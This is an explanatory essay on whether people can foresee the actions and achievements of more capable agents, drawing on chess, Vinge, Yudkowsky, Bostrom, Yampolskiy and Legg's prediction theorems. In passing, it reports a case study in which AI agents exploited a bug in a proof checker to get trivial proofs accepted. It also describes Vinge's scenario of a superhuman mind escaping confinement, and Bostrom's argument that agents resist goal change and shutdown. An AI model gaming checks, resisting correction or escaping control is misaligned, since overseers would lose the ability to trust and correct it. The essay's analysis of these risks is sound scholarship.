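# How Far People Can Anticipate the Behaviour of More Capable Agents

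## The question and where it came from

A club chess player facing the world champion cannot predict the champion's next ten moves, but can predict who will win and will almost never be wrong. The Elo scale rates players from their past results, and the gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score. For a gap of d points, this is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can therefore calculate that a champion rated 2800 should score about 0.999 per game against a club player rated 1600.

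The club player is bad at predicting the champion's exact moves but good at predicting the result of the game and the champion's level of ability. The general question is how far a person can foresee what a more capable agent will do, and whether people tend to underestimate such agents. It comes up whenever someone deals with, or writes about, a mind that is better than their own at something. Much of the discussion since the 1980s has been about future AI systems.

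An agent is anything that chooses among actions according to how well they serve some goal. People, companies and chess programs are all agents, and an agent need not be conscious. One agent is more capable than another in a given domain if it finds better ways of reaching its goals there, but it may not be more capable in other domains. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, could outplay almost anyone at chess but could do nothing else. The domain must also leave room for improvement. Two adults who know the right replies in noughts and crosses will always draw, and no machine can do better against them. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, therefore covers only domains too complicated for perfect play.

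A bounded reasoner has limited time, memory and knowledge, as every human and every real computer does. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that people could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing its computations by hand. They could, but the reader admitted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. The question is interesting only for predictors who have to answer before the game is over.

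### Four claims

Discussions of the subject tend to run together four claims that need separate support:

- Nobody can foresee the exact actions of an agent more capable than themselves.
- Nobody can list all the strategies that such an agent might use.
- People's estimates of what such an agent will achieve err on the low side.
- All this holds for any bounded reasoner, and not just for human beings.

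Chess shows that the claim about actions can hold when the claim about options does not. The rules fix which moves are legal, so the club player can list every move open to the champion, usually a few dozen, and still not know which one the champion will choose. Nobody can list every option in a negotiation or an attack on a computer network. An observer can also miss options that an agent with no greater overall capability would find. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quotes the example of an AI system whose strategies might surprise people even if it were less competent than they are overall, because it searches a region of possibilities that people handle badly.

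Underestimation differs from unpredictability because it gives the error a direction. A club player who can't predict the champion's moves doesn't necessarily think too little of the champion. The champion's rating is based on results, so someone who relies on it can be right on average about how well the champion will do without being able to predict the moves. Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability as Bayesian surprise, the difference between a predictor's beliefs before and after seeing the agent act. This measure has a size but no direction, so it would be high if the champion blundered away a queen, just as it would be if the champion played unexpectedly well.

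People who accept the claim about actions can also overestimate what more capable agents can achieve. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist for whom the principle is named, once suggested (or had one of his characters suggest) that superhuman minds might make any goal attainable if humans can state it and objectively check it. When the physicist Michael Nielsen offered counterexamples in 1998, Vinge accepted that some clear goals are out of reach.

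Connecting the two claims requires an assumption about how the predictor arrives at an estimate. Suppose the club player studies a position, finds the best plan a club player could find, and predicts that the champion will do as well as that plan would. The champion finds better plans, so the estimate will tend to be too low, unless the club player has also overrated the plan. Now suppose the club player instead looks up how the champion has done from similar positions in the past. The shortfall goes away, although the club player is no better at guessing moves. Whether people underestimate more capable agents therefore depends a good deal on which of these procedures they use, and nobody can work that out from the definition of capability.

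The claim about generality extends the other claims from people to every bounded reasoner. Arbital's formulation concerns less intelligent agents of any sort, so it would cover a weak chess program facing a strong one, or an AI system that has to approve the design of its own successor. A finding about human psychology cannot support a claim this general. If people overlook options because of how human memory works, a machine with a different memory may not overlook them.

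### From a rejected story to a named principle

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that learning machines might develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers", a remark that Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph. The vocabulary now used, however, comes from a problem in writing fiction. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) dates Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" to 1962, his last year of high school; the magazine *Analog* printed it in 1966. In the story, experimenters give a chimpanzee human-level intelligence and a wireless link to an enormous database. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge tried something of the kind, but John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor, rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later said that he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward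 way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

Campbell presumably meant that an author cannot show a superhuman mind at work, because the author would have to supply its ideas, and anyone who could do that would already have such a mind. Arbital uses the name Vinge's Law for the rule that fictional characters cannot be smarter than their author. Under this rule, an author can still report that a superhuman hero won.

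Vinge first used the word "singularity" for this difficulty at an AI conference in 1982. The term came from black holes, which let out only a few kinds of information. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling a panel there that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible. His favourite illustration was that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, people could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. This goes well beyond Campbell's claim, because the goldfish can't foresee what people will do and wouldn't understand even if someone told it.

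The best-known statement of the idea is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. He argued that past that point people would have to discard their models.

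The same essay argues that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring freedom. He predicts the escape without saying what the advice would be, much as the club player predicts the winner but not the moves. But he considered this prisoner only weakly superhuman, a human kind of mind running fast. To illustrate strong superhumanity, he asked whether a thousand years of life at high speed would give a dog's mind any human insight. The prisoner's escape therefore doesn't refute the goldfish comparison, but it does show that Vinge was willing to predict outcomes for at least some minds that surpass ours.

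In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson sought a more critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept. He records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on a mailing list from 6 to 20 September. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Michael Nielsen both denied that the future after smarter minds appear is unknowable. Vinge noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that human-level machines were possible, whereas now they most often criticized the claim that the future would be unknowable.

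Vinge conceded a fair amount in his replies. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in some general way, if slowly, and Vinge had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found the more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He confidently defended a milder version. In his message *Singularity* (1998), which Hanson forwarded to the mailing list, Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This claim is comparative, so it is far easier to defend than an absolute limit on understanding. In the same message, Vinge admitted that he should have no business speculating about such things, then ranked several scenarios by likelihood.

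One of the thirteen commentators, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, returned to the problem in two blog posts of October 2008. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an imagined game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their play. To guess either man's next move, he would pick whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the stronger player, he expects Kasparov to win. The companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

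A reader of a later repost, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, objected that coins show the same balance. Nobody can predict each toss, but anybody can predict the rough share of heads in a long run, and the coin is not intelligent. This is a good objection to treating the balance as a test of intelligence. It doesn't refute the more modest point that people can know the outcome without knowing the steps, and the coin is a second example of that.

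Contributors to Arbital later supplied most of the names:

- Vinge's Principle is the claim that one cannot foresee exactly what a smarter agent will do, since foreseeing it would make one as smart.
- Vingean uncertainty is the club player's state of mind, unsure of a capable agent's next action and confident of the result it will reach.
- Cognitive uncontainability is the condition in which an observer cannot conceive of all the strategies an agent might use. In the strong form, the observer would not recognise a winning strategy as such even on seeing it in advance.

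Yampolskiy offers a short proof that AI is unpredictable, and he gives "unknowability" and "cognitive uncontainability" as other names for this unpredictability. It is better to keep the three terms separate, because his definition of unpredictability covers only the specific actions of a system whose goals may be known. He also accepts that statistical prediction can still beat chance, which someone who thought more capable agents were completely unpredictable would have to deny.

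### What different kinds of evidence could show

An argument based on what it means to be a better player applies to any predictor, if it is sound. It can support both the claim about actions and the claim about generality, but it does not establish the size or direction of anyone's error.

Mathematical proofs about finite predictors are equally broad. Some are diagonal arguments, which take a predictor and construct a case that does the opposite of what it predicts. They prove that every predictor of the relevant kind fails somewhere, but not how often it fails on agents that people will actually meet. The constructed case also need not be good at anything other than contradicting the prediction.

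Attempts to predict an agent from records of its past behaviour test whether a weaker predictor can foresee a more capable agent's actions. Each success shows that it can foresee some actions some of the time, and any tenable version of Vinge's Principle has to allow for that.

Psychologists can ask people to list the ways something might happen, compare their answers with a fuller list, and measure how much probability they assign to whatever they left out. The results are evidence about whether people miss options and underestimate what they missed, and they show the direction of the error. But the subjects are human, so the results cannot establish anything about every bounded reasoner. The subjects are also often imagining something other than an agent, so applying the results to more capable agents needs a separate argument.

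Some machines already outperform the people watching them in games and mathematics, which makes it possible to compare what experts expected with what the machines did. But people retell the surprising moves and forget the ordinary ones, so a collection of famous surprises will make underestimation look more common than it is. Forecasts of AI progress are less prone to this selection bias when the forecasters committed to numbers and dates in advance, and they are the most direct evidence of whether expectations run low. However, they mostly concern levels of ability, and a forecaster could predict every test score correctly without being able to predict what the system would do next.

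## The argument that foreseeing a better player means playing as well

The argument for Vinge's Principle is short. With Deep Blue as the better player and a club player as the predictor, it runs:

1. Suppose the club player can name, in any position and before the clock runs out, the move that Deep Blue would make.
2. Anyone who can name a legal chess move can play it.
3. The club player could therefore play every game as Deep Blue would, with the same results.
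4. The club player does not get the same results.
5. There are therefore positions in which the club player cannot name Deep Blue's move.

The reasoning is valid, and it applies equally to a weak chess program in place of the club player and to the people who build the machine. According to Arbital, anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". The qualification is necessary because a programmer could run a second copy of Deep Blue and read its move. This isn't a counterexample, because the programmer and the copy together play as well as Deep Blue.

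The argument holds only if the predictor works out the move alone. A spy who has read a general's orders can foresee the attack without being much of a strategist. Anyone who can name the action must also be able to perform it, which is true of chess moves but not of much else. A spectator may be sure that a pole vaulter will clear five metres without being able to clear that height. The argument therefore applies to agents that are better at choosing actions, but not to those whose advantage is strength or money.

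The argument also doesn't show that an unpredictable player is a better one. A grandmaster can't name all of a beginner's moves in advance either. *Chess and Informatics* gives the score of the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov as 3.5–2.5, which corresponds to a gap of about 58 Elo points, if six games are enough to go by. The argument implies that Kasparov could not have named all of Deep Blue's moves. But he presumably could not have named all the moves of a rival 58 points below him either, which the argument does not explain.

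### Yampolskiy's proof and a graded version

Yampolskiy turns the same idea into a proof by contradiction. It concerns superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. That person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

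The proof reaches its contradiction only if the person is assumed to predict every decision, so it concludes that everyone will get at least one decision wrong. Someone who can predict only some decisions can match only those, which doesn't imply that they are as smart. For example, a novice can foresee that a superhuman chess player will take an undefended queen without being able to play at that level. Yampolskiy needs the version about all decisions because he defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently". He allows that prediction can still do better than chance, and his proof is compatible with someone who is right 99 times out of 100.

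The inference from making the same decisions to being as smart also requires a time limit on each decision. Someone who took a year over each decision might match the superintelligence every time but would still lose to it in a timed contest.

Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. His proof doesn't support this, and chess has many counterexamples. When checkmate is available in one move, a grandmaster will play it and a beginner may overlook it, so the grandmaster is easier to predict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar claim, that uncertainty about a system's actions increases as the system becomes more capable. This may tend to be true over some range of capability. But Yudkowsky, who would guess the same move for Kasparov as for the lesser grandmaster, is equally unsure of both players' moves. Once a player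 is far enough above the observer, extra skill may change only the result the observer expects.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a more detailed version of the proof, using the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it more reward. Predicting such an agent requires knowing its current state, its model of its environment, the value it expects from different situations, and the policy that results. A more intelligent agent has a better model than a less intelligent predictor does, and the essay concludes that the predictor therefore cannot accurately predict what the agent will do. Because models can be better or worse by degrees, prediction should get harder as intelligence rises, possibly without any sudden threshold.

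The weak point is that a predictor needs a model of the agent's choices, not of everything the agent knows. A passenger who knows a city far less well than a taxi driver can still predict that the driver will avoid a flooded street. The essay considers a different objection, that the less intelligent predictor might make up for its worse model with a simpler or faster algorithm. It replies that this is conceivable but unlikely in practice, because intelligent agents have usually been under pressure to be fast and simple too. That is a reasonable guess about the agents people are likely to meet, but a proof by contradiction must also rule out cases that are conceivable but unlikely.

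Neither version of the argument applies where the predictor already plays perfectly, as many adults do at noughts and crosses. The opponent may still be unpredictable, because all nine opening moves lead to a draw with correct play and a perfect player may choose any of them. The argument still applies to chess as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, points out that provably perfect play would require a search too large even for very advanced computers. But a club player can solve many chess positions completely, and in those the argument gives no reason to expect a surprise.

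### What it costs to be unable to name every move

Suppose, for illustration, that the club player guesses Deep Blue's move correctly 40 per cent of the time, and that success on one move doesn't affect the chance of success on the next. Over a game of forty moves, the club player will be right sixteen times on average. The chance of being right all forty times is 0.4^40, or about 1 in 10^16. Even someone who guessed correctly 90 per cent of the time would predict every move in only about one game in 68.

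The result of a game is much easier to predict. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. The two figures are compatible because the first covers a single sequence of moves, while the second covers the enormous number of sequences that end well for the stronger player.

The share of a stronger player's moves that someone can predict is also a poor measure of how well they play. A player who matched Deep Blue on 39 of 40 moves, or 97.5 per cent, but gave away the queen on the last would probably lose. A player as strong as Deep Blue might match far fewer of its moves, because many positions offer several moves of about the same value. The original argument is therefore consistent with a weaker player predicting almost everything a stronger one does, as long as the exceptions are serious enough mistakes.

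An observer may also be able to say what an agent will not do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't knock the board over. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call a competent agent "weakly predictable" when an observer can prove that the agent will avoid at least one of the decisions open to it.

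### RandomBlue

Vinge's Principle still allows someone to assign probabilities to a better player's moves. White has twenty legal moves at the start of a chess game. Someone who gives each a 5 per cent chance will be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the twenty will happen, and this takes no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. A club player can make better predictions by giving sensible moves higher probabilities.

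Suppose that in each position the club player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and another player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random with those probabilities. If the club player gives a knight move 40 per cent, RandomBlue makes it 40 per cent of the time. The club player must then make the same prediction about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

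The difference comes from the moves that the club player can't judge. In most positions, a few moves could be either blunders or deep sacrifices for all the club player can tell, so each gets a little probability. Suppose the probabilities on moves that in fact lose the game add up to 5 per cent per turn. RandomBlue gets through forty turns without making one of them with probability 0.95^40, or about 0.13, so it plays at least one losing move in about 87 per cent of games. Deep Blue doesn't, because the 5 per cent reflects the club player's ignorance of what Deep Blue would do, whereas RandomBlue picks its moves with those probabilities and so actually plays the losing ones.

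A reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't consistently hold both opinions. It would multiply the probabilities along every possible line of play, add up the results for the lines that end in a win, and get the same total for both opponents. The club player can't do this calculation, so they forecast the result from Deep Blue's record. A bounded reasoner can therefore know something about how the game will end that doesn't follow from what it has worked out about the moves. This is the core of Vingean uncertainty, and it applies to machines with limited computing power as well as to people.

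The club player also has reason to react differently to a surprising move from each opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move that the club player had given a 1 per cent chance, the club player will naturally conclude that the move is better than it looks and expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably just drawn a bad one.

Whenever Deep Blue rightly chooses a move other than the club player's favourite, the club player has underestimated that move relative to the favourite. These errors all go in the same direction, although the club player may have judged Deep Blue's move correctly and only overestimated the favourite. But a forecast based on the players' ratings doesn't use these judgements, so even a consistent error about moves need not lead to an error about results.

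How well RandomBlue plays depends on who supplies the probabilities. If every legal move is equally likely, it plays hopelessly. With a grandmaster's probabilities, it would play far better. Someone who always gave 100 per cent to the correct move would turn it into Deep Blue, which the original argument shows a weaker player cannot do.

### Knowing the end without the steps

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, even without knowing where the drive began. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

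A reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable place, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another reader replied that the probabilities for each bounce are enough to work out that the ball will reach the bottom, whereas the probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict who will win without also knowing that he is trying to. The RandomBlue example supports this reply, because a pinball machine with random bounces in the right proportions would behave much as before, but a chess champion who chose moves that way would start losing.

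A third reader proposed the example of a thermostat, where such a difference is harder to find. If it is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, though nobody can predict when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader saw nothing mysterious in this, because the thermostat does whatever brings the temperature back to 20°C. This seems right, and so one can predict an outcome without any theory of intelligence. One does need evidence that the system reliably reaches that outcome under the conditions it will face. A thermostat with a small heater won't keep a room at 20°C in a blizzard, however well it has done in the past, and a record of wins at chess doesn't show how well Deep Blue would do at something else.

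### The case for predicting much more

Chess players know what their opponents want, because the rules define winning. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers agents whose goals may be unknown. He argues for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand. He still describes three ways to predict what such a machine would do.

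The most direct way to predict an agent's goal is to look at its designers. If they can build an agent that stably pursues the goal they choose, then anyone who knows what they want can predict what the agent will pursue, even before it exists. Greater intelligence helps, since it makes the agent more resourceful in pursuing that goal. But the prediction depends on the designers' ability to give the agent the goal they intended, which is in doubt. The essay on unpredictability and alignment argues that small errors about the goal matter more as agents become more capable. Suppose that designers want one thing and train an agent on a measure that usually goes along with it. A weak agent improves both, but a strong agent can push the measure so far that what the designers wanted gets worse. Predictions about the goal therefore have to become more accurate as the agent improves, or confident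 forecasts of the outcome will be wrong.

A machine might also inherit its motives from a human being. A detailed emulation of a particular person's brain might keep some of that person's motives even after being enhanced to a superhuman level. Bostrom warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt these motives. The method also doesn't help with an AI system that doesn't start from a human original.

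His remaining method requires almost no knowledge of the agent's final goal. Some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any purpose, so agents with very different purposes will tend to adopt them. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it does not value its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because a future self with other goals would stop working for the present ones. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise these reasons, so this method may become more useful to a weaker predictor as the agent gets further ahead.

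Bostrom lists exceptions to the prediction that an agent will preserve its goals. It might change them so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be, or to save the space needed to store a complicated goal. The prediction that an agent will try to survive also assumes that it has something left to do. An agent that wants only to finish a single proof has little reason to survive afterwards. The predictions are also very general. Someone who correctly expects an agent to seek resources doesn't yet know which resources it will seek, or from whom it will take them.

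People can also use the same reasoning in reverse, to infer something about an agent from what it has made. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital about people who find a giant alien machine. They could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way of moving energy, and infer that something intelligent had designed the machine, without learning what it was for.

Competition might also make agents more predictable. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that if several independent agents compete, economic rationality will allow people to predict some aspects of their behaviour. An agent that wastes resources loses ground to those that don't, whatever their goals. In the long run, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought the world would probably settle into one of a fairly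 small number of states, each the best possible according to some value that influential people held when the first superintelligence appeared. He granted that it might still be hard to work out which physical arrangement would best serve a given value.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that competition helps very much with prediction. When capable AI systems operate on a large scale among agents who know about them and adapt to them, they create new strategic situations. Nobody can have data on these situations in advance, and the interaction keeps producing more of them. This is a serious problem for predicting strategies from past cases, but less of one for Bostrom's suggestion, which concerned only some aspects of behaviour. For example, competition may drive prices down towards costs even in a market where nobody foresaw the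 products.

### Exclusions

In the same 1998 discussion, Michael Nielsen treated an event as predictable to some extent if one has grounds, even without certainty, for giving different probabilities to different outcomes. He proposed that people could at least "work on excluding some possibilities", and that the laws of physics were a good place to start.

His examples show how much one can exclude without knowing what future technology will look like. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody can do either. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits without new physics. Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value,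 a problem that researchers have proved no ordinary computer can solve efficiently in every case. Yampolskiy quotes a similar example from Arbital, which says that chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents.

These exclusions apply however capable the agent is, and the predictor doesn't need to guess any of its actions. But they must rest on more than a failure to find a way around them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, looked like such a limit until October 2026. That month, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

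The more serious weakness is that the firm exclusions bear little on the questions people usually ask. Genewein and colleagues list limits on any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the time that physical experiments take, and the existence of problems that no program can solve, but observe that these don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Negative results from the theory of computation "may be quite vacuous" in practice, because they often concern exact solutions or worst cases, and approximations can do very well with much less computation. For example, a machine can beat everyone at chess without ever playing provably perfectly. To exclude a practical ability, one would need to prove that even good approximations are out of reach, and the theory is much less helpful for that.

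People can also expect too much of an agent. A physical limit is an upper bound on what the agent can achieve, so it is usually too high as an estimate. The principle that nobody can foresee a better player's moves gives no reason to think that the player will come anywhere near the limit.

### Means and side effects

The strongest reply to all these methods is that, although they often work, a predictor can know an agent's goal and be right that the agent will reach it without knowing how. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. The passenger who is sure of reaching the airport doesn't know whether the friend will run a red light. This hardly matters in chess, because the rules forbid most of the harmful ways to win and losing pieces hurts nobody. Outside a game, people usually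 care about far more than whether the agent reaches its goal. Yampolskiy adds that in harder cases people may know the goal only abstractly, such as making the world better, and then it isn't even clear which outcomes would count as success.

Side effects are outcomes too, so a designer can include them in the goal, but only the ones the designer has thought of. Anyone can tell a driver to obey the traffic laws, but it is much harder to list everything else the driver shouldn't do on the way, especially for a more capable driver, who will have more ways to get there.

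Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which the agents' goal was about as clear as it could be. In a simulated conference, the experimenters gave a group of AI agents increasingly hard mathematical conjectures to prove, and an automatic checker decided which proofs counted. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug in the checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Someone who knew only that the agents were trying to get proofs accepted could have correctly predicted that the checker would accept many proofs, but might well have mistaken this for progress in mathematics. Other agents pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. These reactions would have been at least as hard to predict from the goal as the cheating was.

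## Proofs that every finite predictor fails somewhere, and what simulation costs

Vinge's Principle concerns predictors that are weaker than the agent, but *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves limits on every predictor that a computer can run. These predictors see a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and guess the next one, with unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

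Even on these generous terms, every predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong. A diagonal argument constructs this sequence one symbol at a time, making each symbol the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the earlier ones.

Suppose a rule guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. The sequence 101010... makes every guess wrong. The count is tied before the first symbol, so the rule guesses 0, but the symbol is 1. Now 1 is more common, so the rule guesses 1, but the next symbol is 0. The count is then tied again, and the same two errors repeat forever.

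A very simple rule predicts this sequence perfectly: "guess 1 first, and after that the opposite of the last symbol". The diagonal argument defeats this rule too, with the sequence 000000..., which the rule that guesses the more common symbol predicts perfectly. Each rule is always wrong on a sequence that the other simple rule predicts perfectly, so a sequence that defeats a predictor is no evidence that whatever produced it is clever.

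The errors can also go in either direction. Suppose 1 means an agent passed a test and 0 means it failed. On 101010..., the rule that predicts the more common symbol underestimates the agent whenever it passes and overestimates it whenever it fails. On 000000..., the alternating rule overestimates the agent every time. So although Legg's result applies to every bounded reasoner, human or machine, it isn't evidence that any of them tends to underestimate agents.

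### How complex a good predictor must be

Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and measures the complexity of a predictor in the same way. A program can generate a sequence that defeats a predictor using only a copy of the predictor and a short, fixed set of instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

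A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would also have a complexity below n, so the predictor would have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong. Legg also showed that this bound is nearly exact by describing a predictor that learns all these sequences and whose complexity exceeds n by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of n.

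The bound doesn't rule out a simple mind predicting a complex one. The rule "always guess 0" is about as simple as a rule can be, yet it learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s, which has a complexity of about a million bits. Less trivial rules can learn any repeating pattern, however long and complicated the repeated part is. The bound applies only to a predictor that has to learn every sequence up to some complexity. Someone predicting a single agent has to learn only one sequence, and for any sequence a computer can produce, some predictor is right from the first symbol.

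### Probabilities and deadlines

A predictor that tosses a fair coin avoids always being wrong, because it will match about half the symbols of any binary sequence fixed in advance. Legg showed that no computable predictor can guarantee noticeably better results. A predictor that gives probabilities is defeated by a sequence in which each symbol is the one it assigned the lower probability.

Suppose the predictor uses Laplace's classic rule, which sets the probability that the next symbol is 1 at (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n symbols, k of them 1s. The probability starts at 1/2. If the sequence breaks ties with a 1, the probability then rises to 2/3, so the next symbol is 0, the less likely one. The result is again 101010... The predictor gives the symbols that appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, never more than half. It is also badly calibrated, because a 1 follows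 every time it gives 1 a probability of 1/2.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents it as a conflict between wanting a universal predictor to eventually learn every computable pattern and wanting a computer to be able to run it. A weighted average of all computable predictors would learn every such pattern, but no computer can calculate it, because no program can list exactly those predictors that always return an answer.

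A predictor does much better when the truth is already among its hypotheses. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis on its list a prior weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a bound on this learner's error. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the total expected error over an endless sequence is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w (on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities). If w is one in a million, the bound is less than 14. The learner's errors on the sequence that defeats it add up without limit, so that sequence can't be on its list. How well someone predicts a more capable agent therefore depends a lot on whether the possibilities they have considered include what the agent will do.

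Legg's argument still holds when predictors have to answer quickly. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so if a predictor takes a second per symbol, a program can produce the sequence that defeats it in barely more than a second per symbol. A predictor with far more time than the program could do much better. Legg describes a simple one that, after seeing n symbols, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next symbol using the first one that matches the sequence so far. It eventually learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce.

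This means that the sequences only a complex predictor can learn are ones nobody could compute in practice. The practical obstacle is time much more than complexity. A short program could learn the sequences people might actually meet, but they wouldn't have time to run it. Legg's predictor already needs about 5 × 10^30 steps at the fiftieth symbol.

### Who can defy whom

The diagonal argument assumes that whatever produces the sequence can work out the predictor's guess. In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person could always do this. He imagined someone who wants above all not to be predicted, and who repeats the predictor's calculation to do the opposite. Scriven concluded that the prediction will be false however good the predictor is.

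Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the avoider can both do enough calculation to finish. They saw no reason to believe it. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculations, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and can't defy it. If only the avoider could have finished, the predictor can only guess.

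Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough computing power to defy it, and that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough to foresee what it will do. They deny that a single avoider could defy every possible predictor, which is what Scriven needed. So when two agents know each other's methods, the one with more computing power can evade the other more easily. This supports Vinge's Principle for agents that are trying not to be predicted. Lewis and Richardson note that a weak agent can still let a coin decide, which makes it as unpredictable as anything else that uses a coin.

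A somewhat stronger player cannot be sure of beating an opponent whose method it doesn't know. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studied a repeated game in which two players each choose 0 or 1, and one wins if the symbols match and the other if they differ. The players are finite automata, simple machines whose only memory is which of a fixed number of internal states they are in. To beat a known automaton with n states, meaning to win all but finitely many rounds, a player needs about n states. If it knows everything except the state in which the opponent starts, n² are enough. Makarov proved that a single player needs roughly 2^n states to beat every automaton with n states. For n = 20, the three figures are 20, 400 and about a million (ignoring smaller factors in the theorem).

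Makarov builds on an earlier theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath about players that may pick their automaton at random. If the stronger player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the weaker player's, its advantage shrinks to nothing as both numbers grow. A player with a thousand times as much memory as its opponent might gain almost nothing from it. Although these results concern one very simple game, they refute the idea that a more capable agent can always predict a less capable one.

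### Halting, Rice's theorem and harm

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly for every program and input. His proof is another diagonal argument. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to check whether the second program itself will stop, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

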